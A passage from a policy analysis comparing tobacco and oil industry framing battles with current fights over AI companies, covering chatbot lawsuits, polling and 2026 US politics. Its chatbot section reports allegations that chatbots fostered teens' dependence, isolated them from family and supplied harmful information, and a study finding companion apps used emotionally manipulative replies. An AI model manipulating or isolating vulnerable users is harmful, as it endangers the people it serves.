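In the other study, *RJR Nabisco's Cartoon Camel Promotes Camel Cigarettes to Children* (1991), DiFranza, Richards and colleagues showed an advertisement with the brand hidden to 1,055 high school students in five states and 345 adults renewing driving licences in Massachusetts. Ninety-four percent of the students named Camel, compared with 58 percent of the adults. Camel was the favourite brand of 33 percent of smokers under 18 and 9 percent of those aged 21 and over. In seven surveys from before the campaign, fewer than 0.5 percent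 of young smokers had preferred Camel. DiFranza and colleagues estimated that the brand's sales to minors had risen from $6 million to $476 million a year, a quarter of its total sales.

The before-and-after comparison was weak. The earlier surveys came from Georgia, Louisiana and Minnesota, and only Georgia was in the new study. The researchers used one school in each state, chosen partly because its administrators were willing to take part. Among the 261 students who smoked, Camel's share ranged from 22 percent in Massachusetts to 53 percent in New Mexico.

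The CDC's *Changes in the Cigarette Brand Preferences of Adolescent Smokers* provides a better measure, based on two national US surveys. Among smokers aged 12 to 18 who bought their own cigarettes, Camel's share rose from 8.1 percent in 1989 to 13.3 percent in 1993. If DiFranza's calculation is redone with 13.3 percent, minors account for about a tenth of Camel's sales. That is far below his estimate of a quarter, but well above the figure from Reynolds, whose spokeswoman claimed in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that fewer than 2 percent of Camel smokers were minors. Camel's share of all cigarettes sold was 3.9 percent in both years, so its gains were concentrated among the young. Advertising can't be the whole explanation, though, because Newport gained almost as much among teenagers while its maker cut the brand's advertising.

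DiFranza and colleagues found that nonsmoking students who liked the Joe Camel advertisements were more open to smoking. This doesn't show that the advertisements made anyone start, because teenagers already drawn to cigarettes may like cigarette advertisements for that reason. The campaign may have harmed Reynolds, which makes Camel, more than it harmed children. The economist John Calfee (2000), in *The Historical Significance of Joe Camel*, concluded that it had little effect on youth smoking beyond moving young smokers between brands, but a substantial effect on politics and law.

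Reynolds obtained DiFranza's files, which contained notes of his hypothesis and results he had left out because they weren't statistically significant. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, an American radio series, the company passed the files to a newspaper, which reported that the study might be flawed. Reynolds's chief executive told Congress in 1994 that he would end the campaign if he thought it caused young people to smoke. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he compared the camel to Snoopy, who advertised life insurance without anyone accusing him of selling it to children.

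The company's intentions matter a great deal to a rogue-industry frame, although both research teams wrote that they were irrelevant to public health. A California lawsuit supplied evidence of those intentions. In *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents*, Coughlin and Janecek (1998), lawyers for the plaintiffs, described the company as "desperate" to compete with Marlboro for smokers aged 14 to 24. They argued that it needed minors because 90 percent of smokers start by 18 and most stay loyal to their first brand.

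### What the charge won in law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, declined to act against the Joe Camel campaign in 1994 for lack of evidence. Three years later its investigators had new evidence and urged a complaint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Reveals It Has New Evidence in Joe Camel Case* (1997). In May 1997 the commissioners charged Reynolds with an unfair practice. The point about free choice mattered legally because a practice is unfair only if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm. The FTC argued that children could not, since they did not adequately understand the long-term effects of smoking.

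The vote was three to two. One dissenter, Mary Azcuenaga, wrote that intuition suggested the charges were true but that "intuition alone" was no basis for a complaint. The other, Roscoe Starek, saw insufficient evidence that the campaign caused children to smoke.

Reynolds announced in July 1997 that it would drop the camel. This conceded little, because the industry had already offered to give up the character in settlement talks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FTC Moves To Snuff Out Joe Camel*. But Reynolds refused to sign an order that would have permanently barred the camel and required the company to pay for a ten-year education campaign, Adweek's *FTC Wants RJR To Sign On The Line* reported. The commission took Reynolds to trial but never proved that the advertisements had caused children to smoke. It dropped the case in 1999 because the 1998 settlement with 46 states had already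 prohibited cartoons and marketing to youth.

The FDA's 1995 proposal under Kessler aimed to halve tobacco use by children and adolescents, mainly by restricting sales and advertising, according to CancerNetwork. It failed in March 2000, when the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco.

### Two deaths and the companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI chat product that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker designed it for that. Parents have brought the best-known lawsuits against the companies that make these products.

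Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, and Google, which had hired its founders. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on one of the characters and that the company had designed the app to encourage this. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to his death.

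Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, had become his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him harmful information. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk for years and had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

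Also in August 2025, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, which listed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child as acceptable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after the reporters asked about them. This was stronger material for campaigners than an internal study of harm, because employees had written down what the company would permit.

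Officials moved quickly. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for effects on children, but it did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. Five days later Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The following month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

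California legislated in the same month. Its law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human when they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. People harmed by violations can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companions that could foreseeably cause certain harms. He thought it might amount to a ban. A New York law had similar rules on disclosure and crisis referral. Washington and Oregon passed companion laws in 2026, and the New Mexico order against Meta covers its chatbots too.

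Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls.

### Do chatbots cause harm?

OpenAI and the Raines disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot, and a transcript of what it wrote to a teenager cannot show who is right.

Numbers from the companies don't settle the question either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT. Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots did no harm, but with so many vulnerable users, a rare failure can hurt a lot of people.

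Experiments have produced mixed results. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025, and those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Researchers at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, at least briefly. Some of the same researchers found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative replies, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. That is the best support for the charge of addictive design, although it doesn't show that the replies harmed users.

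In early 2026 Danish psychiatrists reported that they had searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. The search would have missed patients whose clinicians never mentioned chatbots in the records, and it could not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

Evidence on children is thinner. Pew reported in February 2026 that about 12 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In another American survey, 13 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from one, and more than nine in ten of those called it helpful, though their answers don't establish that it was. The effect of months of daily chatbot conversation on a lonely 13-year-old remains unknown. Ethics committees would be unlikely to let researchers assign children to a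 product suspected of harming them, and the companies hold most of the conversations that could be studied instead.

There is good reason to think that chatbots have answered children in crisis dangerously, but little basis for saying how often this changed the outcome. The FTC's dissenters raised much the same objection about Joe Camel. Legislators can require a crisis procedure without settling that question, because the procedure is a small burden even if the danger turns out to be small. A ban for all minors needs better evidence, because it would also take the product from the minors it helps.

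### Who responds to the charge?

In the United States, harm to children carries weight with voters in both parties. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. About 80 percent of the national sample wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Sixty-three percent opposed AI friends for children, including 23 percent who would allow exceptions.

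In an experiment, Toscano and Stone told each participant that a local Democratic or Republican candidate held one position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harming children. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Their institute also campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws.

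An earlier poll gives a rough idea of how much mentioning children adds. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports the views of 1,022 voters on a plan in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. Republicans opposed the plan by 50 percent to 31 percent. When the question cited the loss of protections for children, 68 percent of Republicans agreed that Congress should not stop the states. But 78 percent agreed with a statement that did not mention children and said only that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines". Any reasonable argument seems to have raised agreement, so mentioning children may have added little by itself.

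*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) found that 38 percent of British parents with children under 18 were concerned about AI's effect on children, compared with 41 percent of other adults. If about a quarter of the sample were parents, the margin of error on that difference would be around four points, so the two groups may be equally worried. It is still surprising that parents were not more worried. They were also more likely to have used AI (75 percent compared with 53) and to be excited about it (27 percent compared with 16). Stone suggests that they see their children using it productively. He thinks warnings about harm to children may work best on older women whose children have grown up.

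Concern differed more by gender than by parenthood. Sixty-five percent of women and 51 percent of men were highly concerned about children's safety, the widest gender gap among the five risks he compared. A campaign aimed at "worried parents" could therefore miss many of the people most likely to respond.

### Does child safety fence off everything else?

Daniel Stone also makes the main objection to the frame. He argues that if politicians feel able to protect only children from AI, reform stops at age checks and content filters, which don't threaten the companies' core business, while copyright, jobs and corporate accountability stay off the agenda.

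Some of the companies' behaviour fits his argument. In January 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure on children's safety with AI. Character.AI's restrictions left adults with much the same product, although six of the seven people whose cases lawyers brought against OpenAI in November 2025 were adults. The child-protection frame also adds little to the consent charge, since a rule about teenagers' accounts does not affect whether a company may build superintelligence.

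Campaigners reply that concern for child safety can lead to broader rules, and the history of tobacco regulation partly supports them. Kessler's failed rules of 1996 were about minors. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act revived them 13 years later, in 2009, and also gave the FDA power over the contents of cigarettes sold to anyone. The agency used that power in 2025 when it proposed to cut their nicotine. But the act, which Philip Morris supported, forbids the agency to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

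The evidence from AI so far is more mixed. A California law prompted largely by children's deaths also protects adults through its rules on disclosure and suicidal users. But child safety did not have to come first, since Newsom had signed a separate law two weeks earlier that made the largest developers publish their safety plans.

The public seems to support action on wider AI risks without first hearing about harm to children. In Daniel Stone's survey, 78 percent of Britons wanted the government to have the power to halt risky AI systems, while 67 percent wanted tighter limits on children's use. Toscano and Stone asked Americans when a company should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent chose a chatbot that persuaded a depressed teenager to end his life, 70 percent one that gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent a system that went rogue and shut down a power plant.

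The argument about children may matter more to politicians. When the ten-year block on state AI laws reached the Senate in the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a five-year version that exempted child safety laws. She then withdrew her support because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children, along with artists and conservatives. The Senate removed the block by 99 votes to 1, so an objection made partly on children's behalf helped save state AI laws of every kind.

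The block's supporters adjusted by offering to exempt child safety. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them but keep states' child safety protections. Toscano and Stone's experiment suggests that this exemption could work with some voters. Trump voters nationally were close to neutral about candidates who would limit state AI regulation, although they favoured candidates who would make companies pay for harming children. But in the states Trump won most heavily, his voters turned against Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, even though the question did not mention children.

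## Do the populist right and the progressive left make the same case against AI companies?

Populists on the right and progressives on the left both say that a few very rich men are remaking the country to suit themselves. The Trump voters who turned against Republican candidates for wanting to limit state AI laws share this complaint with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. But the two sides object for different reasons, and they disagree about who should stop these men.

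### Hawley, Bannon and the churches

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the right's case in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He accused AI's advocates of transhumanism, the wish to escape the limits of the human body and mind. He said AI was working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and "operating to install a rich and powerful elite". He treats a job as a source of dignity as well as income, so government payments funded by AI profits would presumably not satisfy him.

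Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, talks more about class and nation. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI would wipe out the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on, and that he expected this to be a major issue in the 2028 presidential election. His feud with Elon Musk over visas for foreign engineers had become public a few months earlier. Bannon sees both the visas and AI as ways to avoid hiring Americans.

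Religious conservatives worry more about what the machines are for. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote to Trump that they supported AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". Others fear for the family. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), the survey that asked about liability for harming children, quotes a father who wrote that ChatGPT had taught his teenage daughter to hate her family and told her it loved her. Nobody checked his story, but it illustrates this audience's fear that a machine will take a parent's place.

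### Wages, surveillance and power bills

Sanders begins with who gets the money. In October 2025 his committee staff warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, but they used ChatGPT to make the estimate, so it deserves little weight. His priorities are clearer from his remedies. He wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, so that workers share in the gains from automation.

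The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wants workers to bargain over how employers use AI, including software that monitors them. Progressives in Congress also worry about surveillance by the government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools among the subjects Democrats plan to investigate.

Opponents of data centres have the most immediate grievance, which is the price of electricity. In November 2025 Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices. One of the Democrats who won had accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" increases, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Georgia Power had raised its rates six times in two years, bringing the typical household's bill to an average of $175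 a month, and was proposing to spend $15 billion on new capacity, mainly for data centres.

The two cases lead to similar demands on jobs. Hawley has said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, which is close to what the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, have asked state legislators to require. The cases differ on whether sharing the companies' profits would solve the problem. A tax that paid every displaced worker a full salary would address much of Sanders's complaint but very little of Hawley's. The Institute for Family Studies would object to a small cooperative that sold AI friends to children as much as it objects to Meta, even though no billionaire would own the cooperative.

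### Reining in the billionaires

The best evidence that the two sides share a villain comes from Britain, where the populist right mostly votes for Reform UK and much of the left for the Greens. In a survey for the *UK AI Compass*, Daniel Stone asked people to choose between reining in the unchecked power of billionaires and supporting the businesses and engineers who drive growth. Overall, 63.5 percent chose to rein in billionaires and 27.1 percent chose to support business. Green voters split 90 to 6, Labour voters 62 to 31 and Reform voters 55 to 34. Conservatives were almost evenly divided, at 47 to 49.

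The wording helped the first option, since hardly anybody supports unchecked power. That option also mentioned AI only as one of the technologies billionaires use, so a Reform voter who has never thought about OpenAI could choose it because he dislikes the rich in general.

Stone tested two versions of the accusation that roughly match the two political cases. In one, billionaires used AI to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages. In the other, they used it to take over and control too much of people's lives and the country. By Stone's figures, the wealth version did slightly better among the most populist groups, though he writes the opposite. Among the people he calls Alarmed Populists, 91 percent backed reining in billionaires after the wealth version and 85 percent after the control version. Most of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance, so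 people already angry at billionaires don't seem to care much which reason they are given.

### Does trust in the state separate them?

Only 18 percent of Stone's sample had any trust in the government's ability to control AI. He argues that worried people move to the Greens if they think the system can be repaired and to Reform if they have given up on it. Reform had gained more in regions where distrust was highest.

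He sorted the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI, and these groups don't fit this pattern. The Pragmatic Sceptics lean Green, with 40 percent intending to vote for the party, and the Disengaged Traditionalists lean just as strongly to Reform. In both groups, 10 percent trust the government to control AI. The Alarmed Populists trust it least, at 3 percent, and they split almost evenly between the Greens, at 28 percent, and Reform, at 25 percent.

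Age and class separate the first two groups much more clearly. Seventy-two percent of the Pragmatic Sceptics live in professional, managerial or administrative households, and 82 percent have used AI. Two thirds of the Disengaged Traditionalists are over 55, and 31 percent have used AI. The two groups gave the same answer when Stone asked whether they trust the state to control AI now. He may still be right that people differ in whether they think the state could be made to work, because he didn't ask them that.

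### Five messages

Stone also ran a dial test of five messages about AI policy, and people rated each one out of 100 at the end. The table gives the final ratings from everyone, from the Alarmed Populists and from the Market Optimists, the group most excited about AI.

| Message | What it asked for | Everyone | Alarmed Populists | Market Optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 75.4 | 84 | 70 |
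| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 | 79 | 69 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 72.2 | 79 | 65 |
| Long-term risk | Safeguards now, to keep AI under human control | 70.4 | 77 | 68 |
| Innovation and growth | A pro-innovation approach with clear rules based on risk | 67.1 | 61 | 75 |

Stone concludes that a message needs a named culprit, a concrete harm and a remedy. The copyright message supports him, because ratings jumped 11.6 points in eight seconds as the speaker reached the line "that's not progress; it's robbery". But only the innovation message lacked a villain, so its low score could be due to one weak script. The other four messages scored within five points of one another.

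The workers message shows how the same complaint can divide the two sides. It opened with a patriotic tribute to British workers, which raised ratings by 12 points in ten seconds, followed by an accusation that global corporations were replacing them and sending the profits overseas. In two focus groups of professionals, most people disliked the opening. One participant, a political historian, said that Reform would use the same framing "and use better". An employment lawyer advised keeping the substance but dropping the flag, and suggested talking about call centres, hospitals and classrooms.

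### China and Musk

The two sides are furthest apart over foreign rivals. Stone asked a third of his sample how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. He asked another third the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the rest with "before China does". Among people intending to vote Reform, 53 percent called it very or extremely important in the plain version, 57 percent in the version about the United States and 69 percent in the version about China. The figures for Green voters were 37, 57 and 34 percent.

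Each subgroup probably had between 150 and 210 people, so only the big movements mean much. Reform voters responded to China and Green voters to America. British campaigners, unlike American ones, can describe the companies as foreign. Adding "US" to "AI technology companies" lowered the companies' net favourability by nine points.

Musk, the most famous AI billionaire, also divides the two sides. Forty-four percent of Reform voters view him favourably, compared with 3 percent of Green voters. A leaflet attacking him would please most Green voters but annoy many Reform voters, including some who want billionaires reined in.

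American conservatives have a similar difficulty with Trump. The left can attack him and the technology companies together, but right-wing populists have to explain why a president they support keeps siding with people they despise. They usually blame his advisers and donors.

### Republican voters and the White House

Toscano and Stone showed voters statements about AI by five prominent people without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's attack on a "rich and powerful elite," and 38 percent agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress. Thirty-five percent agreed with the call by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, to cut red tape. The investor Marc Andreessen claimed that developing AI is "a moral obligation" to ourselves and our children, and 32 percent agreed while 31 percent disagreed.

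The anti-elite statement beat the most enthusiastic one by 12 points, but less than half of respondents agreed with it. It also mentions liberty, work and American ideals as well as the elite, so it is unclear which part people agreed with. The most popular statement, at 60 percent, came from Pope Leo XIV, who said that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". His statement names no villain, which suggests the two sides may share more than anger.

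Bannon wants to stop AI, but his own audience seems to be among the friendliest to it. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, 54 percent had an unfavourable opinion of AI and 43 percent a favourable one. But 53 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement had a favourable opinion. Five months earlier, Pew had found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

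Both results can be right, since a person can like a tool and worry about where it is heading. Republicans may also have warmed to AI because their president promotes it. Republican voters therefore differ with the administration mostly about rules. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 62 percent of all voters thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes.

The administration has preferred to trust the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

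To a populist of either kind, this looks like the powerful promising to supervise themselves. A Trump supporter may see it differently if he trusts the president more than any regulator. Trump encourages that view. Earlier in September he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios (2026), and in October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord gives such voters someone to trust, but it creates no law that anyone can rely on.

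Republicans who wanted an AI safety law had a harder time. White House allies had spent the past year obstructing AI safety bills in Republican-led states, according to Miller and Morris in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, a *Financial Times* report in Arabic translation. Trump had also mocked people who protest against data centres, saying they want to be backward and poor.

### What happened in November 2026

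Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Many of the winners had run against data centres or technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) names Gina Hinojosa, the first Democrat in three decades to win the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Annie Andrews beat a Republican senator backed by a pro-industry group. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

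The left's advocates read this as proof. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans, but they don't say how many candidates who backed it lost. In a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, a list of winners would look impressive for nearly any position Democrats held.

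On the sceptics' side, The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026) cites Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat who founded a technology industry group. He found that Democratic candidates for governor who didn't support data centre bans did better than those who did. That comparison is no more reliable, because candidates in safe states have less need to make dramatic promises. To support its claim, either side would have to compare each candidate's result with the result expected from the district's voting history and the national swing.

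As is common in polling, far more voters agreed that AI mattered than named it as their top issue. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face* (2026). In an October *New York Times* and Siena poll, fewer than 1 percent named them as the most important issue, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, also notes that people who gave AI weight leaned Democratic. Some of them may have been voting Democratic anyway and agreed with their candidate's complaint afterwards.

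The ballot measures are better evidence, since they asked voters only about data centres. Voters in at least 38 places approved restrictions or bans, and almost no measures failed. Of the measures, 21 were in Ohio, which Trump had carried. The numbers are small, however. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, 77 percent of them in favour, and many of these communities were already fighting a particular project. The measures also restrict buildings, so a town can vote overwhelmingly against a data centre without having an opinion about the company that would have rented it.

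A voter who agreed with Hawley had few candidates to choose from. Most Republicans in Congress had sided with the industry, and a *Newsweek* score rated them on average as leaning towards data centres and Democrats as leaning against, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026). The right's case against AI companies came mostly from podcasters, preachers, think tanks and a few senators and state legislators.

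Some Republican activists now want to change that. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who came out of the Tea Party, told Miller and Morris that the party should send the technologists back to Silicon Valley and distance itself from Musk, Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but he did not include Trump. Laura Loomer, a far-right influencer, predicted that the companies would go back to funding the left, which suggests that she objects more to whom they fund than to the technology they build.

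The clearest test of a politician running on AI safety was Alex Bores's campaign for Congress. Bores, a New York legislator who had championed AI regulation, lost a Democratic primary and blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). An industry group had spent more than $8 million against him, so his defeat reflects that spending as much as his message.

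### The fight over state laws

The two camps have come closest to acting together in resisting federal pre-emption, a national law that would override the states' AI laws. The right objects that it would take power from the states to benefit rich donors, while the left objects that it would strip workers and consumers of protection. Both can oppose it without agreeing on anything else, as the Senate's lopsided vote against overriding state AI laws showed in 2025. Republican leaders tried again to pass pre-emption later that year and failed.

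The administration then acted without Congress. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some of these laws were already invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. They still had effects. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI.

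In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a compromise that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covered only the developers of the largest models and would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September Congress had almost no time left to pass anything before the election.

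The election changed the bill. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make federal law a floor, so stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Some state Republicans would welcome her version. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. He withdrew his bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back. He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states, and he said of the pre-emption period that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

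Passing a law together is harder than blocking one. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress sends him, and the two sides want different things from the state. The column in The Blaze argues that the left does not want to restrain the technology, only to control it, "the better to control everything downstream of it". A conservative who believes that will hesitate to create a powerful regulator that the next Democratic president would run. Hawley is a partial exception. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

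Protections for children and electricity customers have better prospects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It is much less certain that both parties can agree on the companies' most dangerous models, because the accord gives Republicans a reason to say that Trump has already dealt with the issue.

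### Who was asked?

Neither camp's main charge is that AI companies are exposing people to a deadly risk without their consent, but both come close to making it. Bannon signed the Superintelligence Statement, which demands public support before superintelligence is developed. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without permission. Novelists also have this narrower kind of consent in mind.

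Sanders is closer to the political sense. When he called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, he said it would "give democracy a chance to catch up". He was mostly worried about jobs and household budgets. Since the election, some Democrats have gone further. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, told Miller and Morris that halting the development of advanced AI and banning superintelligence should top her party's agenda. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause.

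Stone used the word "consent" only in his copyright message, and none of the five statements in Toscano and Stone's survey raised the issue, so neither study can show how voters on either side would respond to the charge. Stone's takeover wording comes closest. It is a complaint about control that doesn't mention danger, and it did about as well as the wording about wealth.

The two camps would probably also disagree about whose permission counts. The Institute for Family Studies looks to parents, Fiefia to the state, Sanders to the national electorate, and the people who voted on data centres in November to their towns.

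## Which defences persuade: personal responsibility, energy access or the race with China?

Companies seldom answer the complaint about permission directly. They usually reply with one of three counter-frames, each disputing a different part of the accusation. A company that talks about personal responsibility disputes the cause, blaming the harm on customers who misused the product. An oil company that says the poor need cheap energy disputes the moral judgement by making its critics seem to be the ones doing harm. An AI company that talks about a race with China disputes the remedy. It can admit that its product is dangerous and that it is moving too fast, and still say that slowing down would be worse.

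### The customer's choice

Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues (2014), in *The Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage*, analysed coverage from 1966 to 1991 and found that the cigarette industry's representatives began to use the personal responsibility argument regularly only in 1977. By the mid-1980s it dominated.

Tobacco companies rarely used the words "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice", according to Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*. In public relations the phrase meant the right to smoke, while in court it meant that people who chose to smoke had only themselves to blame. American cigarette companies won nearly every case that individual smokers brought between the 1950s and the mid-1990s, and Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco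 victim*, call blaming the plaintiff a cornerstone of the companies' strategy. The companies also spent far more on lawyers than the smokers could, so it is unclear from the record how much the argument itself achieved.

Many smokers accept the personal responsibility defence. *Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs* found that smokers who distrusted the companies often still held smokers responsible, and *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation* describes focus groups that were similarly divided over who was to blame. One man said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." Another told a woman in his group that she hadn't been given a real choice, because she didn't know what she was smoking.

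Tobacco companies argue differently with governments. In *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014) reviewed 48 articles and sorted the industry's arguments into 17 types. Personal responsibility is not one of them, although a few complaints about the "nanny state" come close. The companies mostly said that a rule would have harmful side effects, such as lost jobs or tax revenue (32 instances), or that it was illegal (30). Savell and colleagues could not tell which arguments worked best, because the articles often didn't record whether a proposal had succeeded.

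Oil companies use a version of the same defence, blaming global warming on drivers' and householders' demand for fuel. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) compared 76 of the company's paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* with 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Allowing for length, the word "demand" appeared about four times as often in the opinion pieces as in the internal documents. "Consumers" appeared 21 times in the opinion pieces and never in the internal documents, while "fossil fuel combustion" appeared once in the opinion pieces and 48 times in the internal documents.

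Some of the difference comes from the type of writing, since a memo about the atmosphere naturally mentions combustion more than an advertisement does. Supran and Oreskes also concede that consumer demand is part of the problem. They object that the company stressed demand to the public and left out its own part in supplying the fuel and lobbying against alternatives. BP did something similar when it popularised the personal "carbon footprint" between 2004 and 2006.

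The personal responsibility argument has persuaded at least one judge. Californian cities sued five oil companies over climate damage, and Chevron's lawyer told the court in 2018 that emissions came from "the way people are living their lives". William Alsup, who later ruled in the case over Anthropic's pirated books, dismissed the suit that year. He asked whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels" and blame the suppliers. An appeal court set his ruling aside in 2020 on jurisdictional grounds.

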